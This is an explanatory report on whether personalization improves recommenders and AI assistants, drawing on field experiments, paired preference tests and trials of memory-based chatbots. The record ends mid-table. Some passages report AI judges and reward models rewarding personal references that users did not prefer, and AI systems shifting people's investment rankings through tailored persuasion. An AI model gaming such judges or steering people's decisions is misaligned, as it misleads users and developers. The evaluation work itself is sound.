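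The researchers then used the model to simulate three replacements for Netflix's recommender. One recommended titles at random, one recommended the most-watched titles to everyone, and one used matrix factorization, the approach Netflix had used about ten years earlier. Engagement, the probability that someone watches anything on a given day, would fall by 16% with random recommendations, 12% with popular ones and 4% with matrix factorization.

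| Recommendations | Engagement, current system = 100 | Share of the gap between random and current recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 0 |
| Most popular | 88 | 4 ÷ 16 = 25% |
| Matrix factorization | 96 | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% |
| Current system | 100 | 100% |

Showing everyone what is popular recovers only a quarter of the gap, so most of what good recommendations add on Netflix comes from personalization. Matrix factorization recovers three quarters. It accounts for 8 of the 12 points between the popular list and the current system, and a decade of newer work accounts for the other 4. The published losses are whole percentages, so popularity's share of the gap could be anywhere between about 19% and 30%.

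These losses come from simulations, not from an experiment in which Netflix showed real subscribers a page of popular titles. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would be larger, because people trust the current recommendations and would trust worse ones less. Other features of the study probably make the losses look too large. For example, the researchers did not tune the matrix factorization, so a tuned version might lose less than 4%.

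The popular list may not be the best single page Netflix could show everyone. Suppose 60 of 100 viewers watch only thrillers and 40 watch only cartoons. The ten most-watched titles could all be thrillers, which would leave 40 people with nothing to watch. Replacing three thrillers with cartoons would help those 40 without personalizing the page. The study did not simulate a mixed page like this, so the 12% may overstate the improvement over the best generic page. The simulated popular page was also slightly personalized, because it left out titles each viewer had already seen.

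### Selection, exposure and targeting

Zielnicki and colleagues used the same model to study why people watch the titles Netflix recommends. They compared people who receive a recommendation for a title with average users who do not, and divided the difference in viewing into three parts. *Selection* is the extra viewing that would have happened without the recommendation, because Netflix picks people who already like that kind of title. *Exposure* is the effect of recommending the title to an average user. *Targeting* is the additional effect of recommending it to the people Netflix picks, who respond more strongly.

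The following figures are invented but match the proportions in the study. They show how many people in every 10,000 watch a title on a given day.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Users Netflix picks | 161 | 304 | 143 |

The full difference is 304 − 10 = 294. Selection accounts for 161 − 10 = 151, exposure for 20, and targeting for 143 − 20 = 123. The study's actual shares were 51.3% for selection, 6.8% for exposure and 41.9% for targeting.

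About half of the difference would therefore exist even if Netflix recommended nothing. A company that credits its recommender with every play that starts from a recommendation will credit it with this half too. Exposure is small compared with the other two parts, but a recommendation still roughly triples an average user's chance of watching a title. With matrix factorization, the three parts would be about equal.

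These shares describe individual titles and aren't a breakdown of the 12% loss in total viewing. If Netflix stops recommending a drama, many of its viewers will watch something else. Targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Almost everyone already likes the biggest hits, and the few people who would enjoy a very obscure film may be hard to identify.

### Field experiments

In a field experiment, a service gives real users different recommendations, so the result doesn't depend on a model of how people choose. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that Spotify ran for two weeks in 2019 on 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try" in the same place on the home screen. For one group, a model chose the podcasts using each person's music history and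 demographic details. Each person in the other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 77 to 99 for every 1,000 users. The increase came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, while those who would have played one anyway streamed slightly fewer. The row disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, so the experiment mainly tested whether personalization could get people to start listening to podcasts. The comparison group's list already used three demographic facts about each person, so the result shows what adding music history gained. The gain over one list for everybody might well be larger.

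The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten tested a much smaller amount of personalization. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, followed about 56,000 of its subscribers for roughly a month from the end of November 2023. The newspaper normally ranks most of its mobile front page by popularity, recency and how often people have clicked each article. For half the subscribers, a personal score from matrix factorization made up 20% of the ranking. Editors still chose the top four articles and decided which others were eligible.

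The share of displayed articles that readers clicked rose by 14.6%, which sounds similar to the result on Netflix. But this rate is clicks divided by articles seen, and most of the change came from the second number:

| | Articles seen per reader | Clicks per reader | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalized | 22.5 | 11.8 | 52.4% |
| Personalized | 19.8 | 11.9 | 60.1% |
| Change | −11.7% | +1.2% | +14.6% |

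If readers had seen as many articles as before, the extra clicks would have raised the rate by only about 1%. Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that readers found interesting articles with less scrolling. This is plausible, because readers clicked slightly more and did not abandon more of the articles they opened. But someone who got bored and left early would also have seen fewer articles. The rates are high partly because the analysis left out articles that nobody clicked.

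Their review of earlier tests includes two that compared personalized news with recently popular articles. On Google News in 2007, personalized recommendations got 38% more clicks. On Forbes.com a few years later, the best of 20 methods raised the click-through rate by 37%, from about 1% to 1.4%. The Forbes researchers found popularity hard to beat. In a later competition using live news sites, simple methods based on popularity and recency often did as well as more complicated ones.

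The largest reported effect comes from Alibaba, China's biggest online retailer. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes an experiment on 555,800 customers that simulated a legal ban on using personal data for recommendations. According to Harvard Business Review (2024), purchases fell by 81% when the algorithm had no personal data, and well-known products and larger sellers got more exposure. An 81% fall means purchases were about five times as high with personal data as without it.

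That figure is hard to believe if it covers everything these customers bought, since they could still search for what they wanted. It more likely counts only purchases made through the recommendations. The comparison may also have been easy to beat, because an algorithm designed to use personal data can work badly without it. A carefully chosen bestseller list might have lost fewer sales.

Zielnicki and colleagues cite *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024), by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, as evidence that personalized recommendations increased consumption at the furniture retailer Wayfair compared with a non-personalized benchmark.

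### The effect of recommending a film at all

An experiment can also show that recommendations work without showing that personalization does. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,006 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. One film from each group, chosen at random, could be recommended to the user. Another could be included in a survey but not recommended, and the third was a control.

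Over about six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films that could appear only in the survey, and 3.2% of those that could be recommended. These figures cover only groups in which the site had used at least one of the films. Reminding users that a film existed therefore had little effect on viewing. Recommending it had a much larger effect, partly because users learned from the recommendation. They were more likely to open the film's details page, and those who had been very unsure about a film moved closer to the site's prediction.

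The site rated all three films as about equally good matches for the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether personal predictions beat a popular list. People might also have watched more of the popular films if the site had presented them as top picks.

### Why the gains differ

The results are easier to compare when each is expressed as a gain over the popularity baseline. For example, a 12% loss from switching to popular titles on Netflix equals a gain of about 14% from switching back, because 100 ÷ 88 ≈ 1.14.

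| Service | Baseline | Outcome | Gain from personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftenposten | Popularity, recency and past clicks | Clicks per reader | 1% |
| Netflix (simulated) | Most-watched titles | Chance of watching anything that day | 14% |
| Spotify | Podcasts popular with similar people | Podcast streams per user | 29% |
| Forbes.com | Recently popular articles | Click-through rate | 37% |
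| Google News | Recently popular articles | Click-through rate | 38% |
| Alibaba | Recommendations without personal data | Purchases, probably through recommendations | About 400% |

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. In the Spotify experiment, streams that began on the home screen, where the row appeared, rose by 56%. Streams from the rest of the app rose by 10%, and total streams rose by 29%. Only the total shows how much more people listened. Recommendations can also take clicks from other parts of a page. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a later Google News test in which a better personalized system got 30% more clicks on its recommendations, but the home page as a whole got no more clicks than before.

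The same difference explains why recommendations can seem to account for most of what people watch. Holtz and colleagues quote a 2008 estimate that recommendations drive 60% of choices on Netflix. In the simulation, the loss from random recommendations is only 16%, because people who lose a good recommendation can search, continue a series or choose something else from the page.

Catalogue size probably matters too. Aftenposten's readers clicked on only 1,621 different articles during the test, and many people want to read the day's main stories. A short list of popular items can therefore cover much of what they want, but only a tiny part of what Alibaba's customers might need. However, these services differ in many other ways, and none of the experiments varied catalogue size alone.

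A popular list also works better when people want the same things. This would explain why PARE beat the personalized models on Douban's films but lost to them on video games. Taste can also vary within a catalogue, since on Netflix moderately popular titles gained more from targeting than the biggest hits did.

The effect of having more data about someone is less clear. At Aftenposten, personalization raised the daily click-through rate by 10% for the least active readers and 21% for the most active. But the researchers grouped readers by their clicks during the test, which personalization could have changed. Ji and colleagues found that the popularity list was most accurate for people with the fewest ratings, so personalization has more room to improve on it for heavy users. Sun, however, describes studies in which personalized models also made worse recommendations to people with longer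 histories. Heavy users may be harder to predict because they have already seen the obvious choices. An evaluator should report the gain over popularity separately for light and heavy users, because accuracy can fall while the gain rises.

### From engagement to benefit

All these experiments measure what people clicked, watched or bought. An extra click may be enough of a benefit for a company selling advertisements, but the person clicking may find a good article or waste five minutes. Zielnicki and colleagues avoid any precise claim about how much viewers gain from Netflix's recommendations, although they expect people who are better off to keep their subscriptions.

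The variety of what each person consumes can fall as engagement rises. Holtz and colleagues sorted podcasts into 13 categories and measured how widely each person's listening was spread across them. Among people who played at least one podcast, this measure was 11.5% lower with personalization. Some of the drop could have come from new listeners who tried only one show, but the researchers also estimated a drop among people who would have listened either way. However, listeners differed more from one another in what they played, so the group as a whole covered a wider range.

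This makes it easy to misread claims about diversity. In the Netflix simulation, switching to popular recommendations raised a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared audience shares of all titles, by 42.5%. With personalization, Aftenposten's clicks were spread slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections. Both results concern the whole audience, which can look diverse even if one reader sees only sport and another only politics. In another field experiment, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found the reverse of the Spotify pattern, with individual variety steady or higher and the group's variety lower. The effect therefore depends on the system and on how researchers measure variety.

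A narrower choice matters more when people are trying to learn than when they only want to relax with a crime podcast. In *Algorithmic Personalization of Information Can Cause Inaccurate Generalization and Overconfidence* (2025), Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner had people learn unfamiliar categories of invented creatures. When a system personalized for clicks chose what they saw, they sampled a narrower range of information, then judged new examples less accurately and were too confident in their wrong answers.

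An evaluator who counted only clicks would have missed this harm. The learners could not easily have reported it either, since they felt sure of their answers and did not know what they had missed. The researchers could detect it because they later tested everyone on the full range of examples. This was a short task with made-up material, so we can't use it to estimate how much news feeds cause people to misunderstand the world. But it shows that a system can attract clicks while leaving its users with worse knowledge.

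Services can include similar checks in their own experiments. Aftenposten recorded how often readers left an article within five seconds or after scrolling through less than a tenth of it. The rate was 1.5% with and without personalization, which makes it unlikely that the extra clicks came from misleading headlines. Time spent on each opened article rose by less than 2%. These measures reflect readers' interests better than clicks do, but they don't show whether anyone was better informed.

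A company can improve outcomes for users without losing money. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2021 study of Japan's most popular news app, which found that low-quality articles often attracted many clicks but readers tended not to finish them. When the app limited its personalized recommendations to high-quality articles, the advertisements placed among them produced more sales.

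## Measuring what assistants gain from knowing the user

A streaming service can show a viewer only one home page at a time, so most tests of recommenders compare different people. With an assistant, the same person can read both versions. In a paired test, a researcher takes a question from the user, has one model answer it twice, with and without the user's information, and asks the user which answer they would rather have received. The answers carry no labels and should appear in random order, since people may favour whichever comes first. A simple score is

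net preference = share preferring the personalized answer − share preferring the generic answer

Pairing removes the effect of differences between people, such as how generously they give marks. Random variation between the model's answers is also less of a problem here than in a test of whether the output depends on the user. Users have no reason to favour one run of the model over another, so these differences cancel out over many questions. They still add noise, and a small advantage takes many judgements to detect. If users chose the personalized answer 55% of the time, an evaluator would need about 780 independent judgements, excluding ties, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

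### Answers to people's own questions

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people took this test with questions they had asked ChatGPT. Each ran a prompt in their own account to generate a profile of themselves and a list of their recent questions, then added things they had done in the past month. For each question, the researchers retrieved the nine memories most similar to it, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered with and without those memories.

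The memories came with one of three instructions. The conservative one told the model to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. The ordinary one told it to use memories where relevant, and the aggressive one told it to look for connections to the user's life even in factual questions. The researchers kept 821 judgements after discarding careless and incomplete ones.

| | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same | Net preference |
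|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instruction | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% | +2.7 |
| Ordinary instruction | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% | −3.2 |
| Aggressive instruction | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% | −14.7 |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% | +9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% | +11.6 |

Pushing the models to use more personal information made their answers less popular. Even with the conservative instruction, memory had only a small lead, which chance could explain. The choice of model mattered more, but the figures for individual models call for some caution because no mix of the three could produce the overall result for the ordinary instruction. Any mix in which 38.7% preferred memory would have at most about 17% ties, and the published figure is 19.4%. The per-model and overall figures probably come from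 different sets of judgements.

Two examples from the study suggest when memory helps. One person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the model gave general advice and asked what "them" meant. With memory, it found a plan to watch a Spider-Man trilogy and suggested one film a night, and the person slightly preferred this answer. Another person asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The model with memory scheduled the main session for noon because the user's profile described that as their most productive time. The person thought the generic schedule, which added a rehearsal that evening and a final check the next morning, was much better. Neither person gave a reason, but only the question about films was unclear without memory.

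The study shows whether people like what memory does when it changes an answer substantially. A language model first screened each person's answer pairs and kept the 15 in which memory made the largest difference. According to the main text, it chose from 100 questions per person, but the prompt in the appendix asks for only 30. If memory makes little difference to the answers to most questions, users would often rate a randomly chosen pair as about the same. Estimating the benefit in everyday use would require a random sample of questions.

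The instructions also told users that the answers differed in their use of memory, and users could recognize an answer that used memory when it mentioned their own habits. Removing the labels therefore can't fully separate the quality of an answer from how people feel about an assistant that remembers them.

Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had originally called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Such inconsistency makes real preferences look weaker. If people picked the answer they truly prefer 80% of the time, they would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and a true split of 60 to 40 would look like 56 to 44. Random inconsistency shrinks a lead but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain why people disliked the aggressive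 answers.

Some of what users preferred was unrelated to memory. In the researchers' model for predicting strong preferences, the best predictors were headings and length, followed by the relevance of the memories. People tended to choose the memory answer when it had more headings than the generic one or was longer. Evaluators should therefore keep length and layout similar in both answers, or adjust for them in the analysis.

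### Automatic judges favour memory

Asking users takes time and money, so developers often have another language model judge the answers. The study tested such judges on 291 pairs of answers, one written with memories of the user and one without, in which users had strongly preferred one answer. Users chose the memory answer in 45% of these pairs. GPT-5.2, given the question, the memories and both answers, chose it in 67% and agreed with the user in only 58%. A judge that always chose the answer without memory would have agreed in 55%. GPT-5.2's average confidence rating was 74 out of 100 when it was wrong and 77 when it was right.

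Skywork, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the memory answer higher in 81% of pairs when its input included the memories and in 20% when it didn't. The answers were the same both times, so the difference must have come from including the memories.

Telling GPT-5.2 not to reward personal references for their own sake raised its agreement with users only to 60%. A model trained on users' own choices reached 73% on people outside its training data. A developer who relies on an untested judge could make an assistant mention personal details more often and see its scores rise, even as users like its answers less.

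### Five days of personalized advice

A test of single answers can't show how conversations change as an assistant gathers information about a user. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The control chatbot started afresh each day. The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the survey chatbot received a description based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values. Everyone completed the questionnaire, so filling it in could not explain any difference between the groups.

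Participants noticed the personalization. At the end, they rated how well the chatbot knew them and how much it had personalized its responses. Ratings were higher than the control group's by d = 0.67 in the memory group and d = 0.79 in the survey group, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the memory group would give a higher rating than a random person from the control group about 68% of the time. For the survey group, the figure is about 71%.

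Yet people did not feel closer to the personalized chatbots or find them more competent or useful. Ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, by 0.15 points a session for closeness and 0.14 each for competence and usefulness. Average closeness over the trial was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of d = 0.30 or more, so it could have missed smaller effects.

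*Tailored to you* summarizes an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which also found that giving a chatbot access to past conversations did not make it more appealing or improve people's social and emotional health. This access did make people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

### A difference on the first day

In the DeepMind trial, advice uptake after the first session was lower than in the control group by d = 0.35 with memory and d = 0.41 with the survey. The memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day, so remembering them cannot explain the lower uptake in its group.

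The researchers suggest in a footnote that instructions on how to personalize may explain the difference, since the memory chatbot already had the same ones as the survey chatbot. As printed in the appendix, these instructions also told the chatbot to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, which the control chatbot's instructions did not. Any of these instructions could have changed the advice without any information about the user.

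The researchers propose that people resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That could be true of the survey group, but it is a poor explanation for the memory group, whose chatbot knew no more about them than the control did. If the memories had affected advice uptake, the gap between the memory and control groups should have changed as memories accumulated over the week, but it did not change significantly. In the survey group, uptake rose faster than in the control group and largely caught up.

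Some differences appeared in people's behaviour but not in their ratings. People in the memory group increased the number of personal disclosures in their messages faster, but did not describe their conversations as more intimate. In a separate task, people who had used the memory chatbot accepted more of an AI's plausible suggestions but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers had not registered these comparisons in advance and tested many outcomes, so either result could be due to chance. None of the results shows whether the advice improved anyone's relationships.

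### Writing a marketing campaign

The best evidence of a gain comes from a task in which other people could judge the finished work. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, asked 331 people to write a short marketing campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown steak. Everyone worked with GPT-4o, which had a description of the company and an initial idea. The participants fell into three groups:

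- The generic assistant had no information about the user.
- The personalized assistant had a summary of the user's personality, abilities and creativity, and another of an interview about their marketing experience and way of working.
- The "partially personalized" assistant had the same kinds of summary, but about a different participant.

GPT-4o-mini scored each campaign from 1 to 10 without knowing which assistant helped write it. Campaigns written with the personalized assistant scored 0.59 points higher than those written with the generic one. People with the personalized assistant also trusted it more and found it more helpful, though most people in all three groups thought their assistant was tailored to them.

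The personalized assistant produced campaign material more often and asked questions less often, which suggests that users had less to explain because it had their profile. Its users sent 2.3 fewer messages on average. This may be a benefit, but it complicates the estimate of quality because the analysis adjusted for the number of messages, and each extra message was associated with a score 0.06 points higher. Without this adjustment, the gain in score would probably be closer to 0.45 points.

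Kelley and colleagues checked the AI judge against other language models, which also gave the personalized group higher scores, by about 0.35 points. When the judge used criteria for an employee review or a cybersecurity company instead, the advantage disappeared, so the personalized campaigns were not simply better written. The judge saw only the campaign, not the user's profile, so it could not reward a personal reference just for matching a memory, as the judges in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* seem to have done.

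The check against human experts is less reassuring. Two hundred managers, consultants and market researchers compared pairs drawn from 100 campaigns. Their ratings correlated well with the AI's (r = 0.72) but showed no significant difference between the generic and personalized groups (p = 0.14). The difference was in the same direction as in the AI's ratings, and 100 campaigns may have been too few to detect it. Still, a high correlation doesn't rule out bias. An AI judge that added half a point to every campaign from one group could still rank most campaigns much as the experts do.

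### Whose profile, and compared with what?

The group with another participant's profile helps show whether the information has to be about the user. When the AI judge compared campaigns in pairs, the user's own profile added 80 Elo points, equivalent to beating a generic campaign about 61% of the time. A stranger's profile added 39 points, equivalent to about 56%, and this gain was not statistically significant. However, by a rough calculation from the published figures, the 41-point gap between the two profiles is only about as large as its standard error. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the particular user and how much from having any profile at all.

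Kelley and colleagues also had the AI write 100 campaigns on its own. Every one scored 8 out of 10, as high as the top third of the campaigns that people wrote with an assistant. If the only aim is a high score from this judge, the best generic system may be one that writes the campaign without a person, and the experiment does not show that personalization beats it.

The AI's own campaigns were much more alike, which matters to a company that wants to stand out. Kelley and colleagues measured creativity by how far a campaign's themes were from the average. People's campaigns scored 53.7 with the generic assistant and 52.3 with the personalized one, so personalization did not raise creativity overall. Among the top-scoring third of campaigns, the personalized ones scored 20.5 points higher on creativity. But personalization had already affected which campaigns reached the top third, so the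 people who made the personalized and generic campaigns in that group may differ in other ways. Campaigns in this group made with a stranger's profile also scored higher than the generic ones, by 15.5 points.

### Changing decisions

In the stock-picking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people changed their decisions without forming a better opinion of the AI. The experiment tested two kinds of personalization separately. In style-based personalization, the AI adapted its way of speaking to the user's personality, and in context-based personalization, it connected its arguments to facts such as the user's job, income, age and values. The AI used the same evidence and sequence of arguments in all groups. The researchers also rotated the ranking it defended through all six possible orders, so its position did not depend on the user.

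The study measured how far participants moved towards the AI's ranking of the stocks. It added up how many places each stock was from its position in the AI's ranking, then calculated how much that total fell. If the AI ranked the stocks A, B, C and a participant started with B, A, C, the distance was 2, because two stocks were each one place away. If the participant ended with A, B, C, they had moved 2 points towards the AI. Context-based personalization raised the average movement from 0.98 to 1.48, while style-based personalization had no reliable effect.

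Context-based personalization significantly changed only one of eight measures of what people thought. Their average rating of how much the AI had influenced them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. For six of the other measures, the data were inconsistent with a difference larger than 0.4 standard deviations. Likeability fell from 4.19 to 4.00, which was not a significant change, but it could have changed by more than 0.4 standard deviations.

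The effect on decisions also depends on how researchers measure decisions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each stock. After the conversation, their ratings of the AI's first choice rose relative to those of its last choice by 27.6 points with context-based personalization and by 27.4 without it. Personalization changed how people ranked the stocks but, on these ratings, did not make them more inclined to invest as the AI suggested.

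None of this counts as a benefit to the user. Rahman and colleagues chose stocks that people could reasonably rank in any order, so moving towards the AI's ranking was neither better nor worse for the participants, though it could matter to a company selling one of the stocks. The participants also risked no money, and they might have been harder to persuade if they had.

### Political persuasion

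Tests of political persuasion have produced mixed results, partly because they use different comparisons. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments personalized using people's demographic details or initial opinions. According to *Tailored to you*, the personalization had only a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. Rahman and colleagues cite two other studies in which AI-written political messages tailored to a person's demographic and political profile were no more persuasive than untargeted ones.

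Some studies that appear to show a large effect do not isolate personalization. Rahman and colleagues describe short online debates in which an AI that knew its opponent's demographic profile changed people's minds more often than human debaters did. The AI may have been more persuasive for other reasons, so this does not show what the profile added. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality than when they did not. An advertisement written for the wrong personality may be less persuasive than a generic one, which would exaggerate the benefit of a match. These ratings may also differ from the advertisements' effect on people's opinions.

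Conversations in which an AI tailored its arguments to the person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. This result has the same problem, because the 20% reflects the whole conversation, including the evidence the AI presented, and not just the tailoring.

However, personalized messages can work better than generic ones. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. As *Tailored to you* reports, these messages were more persuasive than non-personalized ones in marketing, politics and health, and affected how much people were willing to pay or donate. Rahman and colleagues also cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailoring helped change behaviour.

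One possible explanation is that personal facts help most when they are relevant to the decision. Someone's age and income affect how much investment risk they can take, and a smoker's reasons for smoking affect which advice will be useful. The same details may be little help in predicting which argument on immigration would persuade someone, so giving everyone the same strong argument could work almost as well as tailoring it.

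### Tasks, outcomes and comparisons

The four main experiments added different kinds of information and measured different things:

| Study | Information added | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Nine memories | User's choice between two answers | Net preference from +3 to −15 points |
| *Tailored to you* | Past conversations or a questionnaire | Closeness, competence and usefulness | No gain detected |
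| Kelley and colleagues | Psychological profile and marketing interview | Quality of a campaign, rated by AI | +0.59 points out of 10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographic details and values | Movement towards the AI's ranking | From 0.98 to 1.48 |

The task probably explains some of the disagreement. Stored information is most useful when it is relevant to the task and the user hasn't already provided it. In the DeepMind trial, people spent at least 15 minutes a day describing their relationships, so even the control chatbot learned a good deal about them. In the marketing experiment, the interview covered the skills and working habits that the task called for, and the assistant had this information from the start.

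The method of personalization may also matter. All four experiments put the user's information in the prompt, but in the PRISM-X study, people preferred answers from models fine-tuned on preference data to both generic answers and answers personalized through the prompt. Tests of memory systems have also shown that an assistant can recall a fact about its user and still fail to act on it.

Personalization can improve one outcome without improving another. An assistant can help someone write a better marketing campaign without the writer feeling close to it, and an argument can persuade someone without improving their opinion of the AI that made it. An evaluator who wants to know whether personalization helps people make decisions should therefore check the decisions as well as ask which answers people like.

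Finally, the comparison has to show which part of the system produced a gain. Consider an experiment with four versions of an assistant and these invented scores:

| Instructions | Profile | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 6.0 |
| Personalize | None | 5.8 |
| Personalize | A stranger's | 6.1 |
| Personalize | The user's own | 6.4 |

The fully personalized assistant scores 0.4 higher than the standard one. Including the other two versions separates this gain into three effects: the instructions lower quality by 0.2, having any profile raises it by 0.3, and having the right person's profile raises it by another 0.3. If an assistant that used the same fixed profile for everyone also scored 6.1, it would be the best generic version, and the benefit of personalization would be 0.3.

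None of the four experiments included all these versions. Kelley and colleagues tested a stranger's profile but not an assistant with personalization instructions and an empty profile. The memory group in the DeepMind trial had such an assistant, but only on the first day. An evaluator could run all four versions on a random sample of real requests and report results separately for requests that leave out something the profile contains. A single average could hide a large gain on questions like the one about the films and a loss on questions like the one about the presentation.

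## Testing whether users can tell when a system is personalized

Researchers usually measure perceived personalization with a questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about a system. ResQue, a questionnaire for recommenders by Pu and Chen, includes "The items recommended to me matched my interests." In a trial of AI support for stressed students, Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions*, used three more direct statements:

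- "The suggested activity felt personalized to my specific situation."
- "The system understood my situation and concerns when suggesting the activity."
- "The activity reflected information I shared in a way that felt relevant."

Agreement with the ResQue statement shows that the recommendations suited someone, not that the person thought they were personalized. If a streaming service showed the same comedy to 100 people and 80 enjoyed it, most of the 80 would agree that it matched their interests, even though the service used no information about them. If another service used a man's viewing history to pick a documentary that he disliked, he would disagree with the statement even though the recommendation was personalized.

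Asking people whether an output was "personalized" doesn't fully test whether they can detect personalization, because people who like an output may decide that it was made for them. An evaluator can ask separately whether people liked the output, whether it fitted their needs, and whether they think someone else would have received the same one. Only the last question is about what caused the output.

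### What perception scales measure

The framework by Knijnenburg and colleagues connects a system's features to its users' behaviour. A feature such as the algorithm affects what users perceive, for example the quality of the recommendations. These perceptions affect their experience, which includes their opinion of the system, how hard they found it to choose, and how satisfied they are with their choice. Experience and behaviour influence each other, and users' expertise, trust and privacy concerns can also affect both.

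Researchers typically measure each perception with at least seven statements, some positive and some negative. They use factor analysis to find which answers rise and fall together, then remove statements that don't belong with the rest. Removing them makes the score more reliable, but it can't separate liking from perceived personalization if people who like an output also tend to call it personal.

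In one trial, 43 staff and partners of a Microsoft research centre used a video site for half an hour. The site gave 18 of them recommendations based on their ratings and gave the other 25 random clips. Everyone was told that rating clips would change the recommendations. It did for both groups, but the second group only got more random clips.

People who received personalized recommendations thought the recommendations were better, and this perception statistically accounted for their greater satisfaction with their choices and higher opinion of the system. They also watched more clips to the end. Across both groups, people who found the system more effective clicked on fewer clips and spent less time watching, probably because they browsed less. Comparing the systems by viewing time alone could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which was better.

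People in the trial noticed a difference in quality, but the scale did not measure whether they thought the better clips had been chosen for them. Random clips are also a weak baseline, as Knijnenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

### When perceived and measured quality differ

People may not notice when one recommender is more accurate than another. Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin (2012) built seven versions of a film recommender with the same interface and catalogue but different algorithms. They measured each version's accuracy and had a separate group of 30 people judge it, for 210 people in all. The algorithm mattered less to perceived quality than the researchers had expected.

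Knijnenburg and colleagues describe two earlier comparisons. In one, users rated the most accurate of six algorithms as the least helpful. In the other, users were most satisfied with the least accurate of five. According to the framework, greater accuracy may fail to improve people's experience for several reasons. The difference may be too small to notice, or people may notice it and not care. They may even like a few bad recommendations on the list, because these make the final choice easier to justify. Differences between users can also hide a real effect.

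The gap between perception and measurement also appears in a much larger body of research. *Two Essays on the Consumer's Decision-Making Assisted by Recommendation Agents* (Poirier, 2025) combined 472 results from 125 studies of shopping aids that recommend products or services. The studies compared these aids with no help, advice from other people, or simpler tools such as search filters. Some measured effort and quality by asking shoppers. Others measured effort by the time shoppers spent or the information they looked at, and quality by how good the final choice was.

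The table gives the average effect of having an aid, in standard deviations. The figures for actual effort and quality come from adding Poirier's published estimates.

| | Perceived by shoppers | Measured from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | −0.26 | +0.04 |
| Decision quality | +0.06 | +0.27 |

Shoppers felt they had saved effort, although on average they had not. Their choices improved, but it is unclear whether they noticed. The estimated effect of the aids on perceived quality is slightly positive and could easily be zero, even though Poirier's abstract describes the aids as lowering it. The gap between perceived and actual quality is less certain than the gap for effort. It shrinks from 0.21 to 0.15 after adjusting for the type of comparison and other study features, and is then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.064).

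Shoppers thought the shopping aids saved them more effort when they were asked to state their preferences, but being asked had a much smaller effect on how much effort they actually spent. Poirier suggests that people who are asked about their needs can see that the system is working for them. Being asked did not reliably change how good shoppers thought their decisions were.

These results are about recommendation aids in general, and the analysis did not isolate personalization. But they are a reason not to treat shoppers' opinions and measured benefits as substitutes for each other.

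### The detection test

If people rate a personalized assistant 5 out of 7 for personalization, they may have noticed that it was tailored to them, or they may give every assistant a 5. To distinguish these possibilities, a detection test randomly assigns people to a personalized or a generic system and asks everyone whether their system was personalized. The hit rate is the share of the personalized group who say yes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the generic group who say yes.

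In the marketing experiment by Kelley and colleagues, about 90% of people whose assistant had a profile said it was tailored to their preferences. This sounds like strong evidence that people noticed, but 72.4% of the generic group said the same. With 100 people in each group, the answers would be roughly:

| | Said it was tailored | Said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a profile | 90 | 10 |
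| Generic assistant | 72 | 28 |

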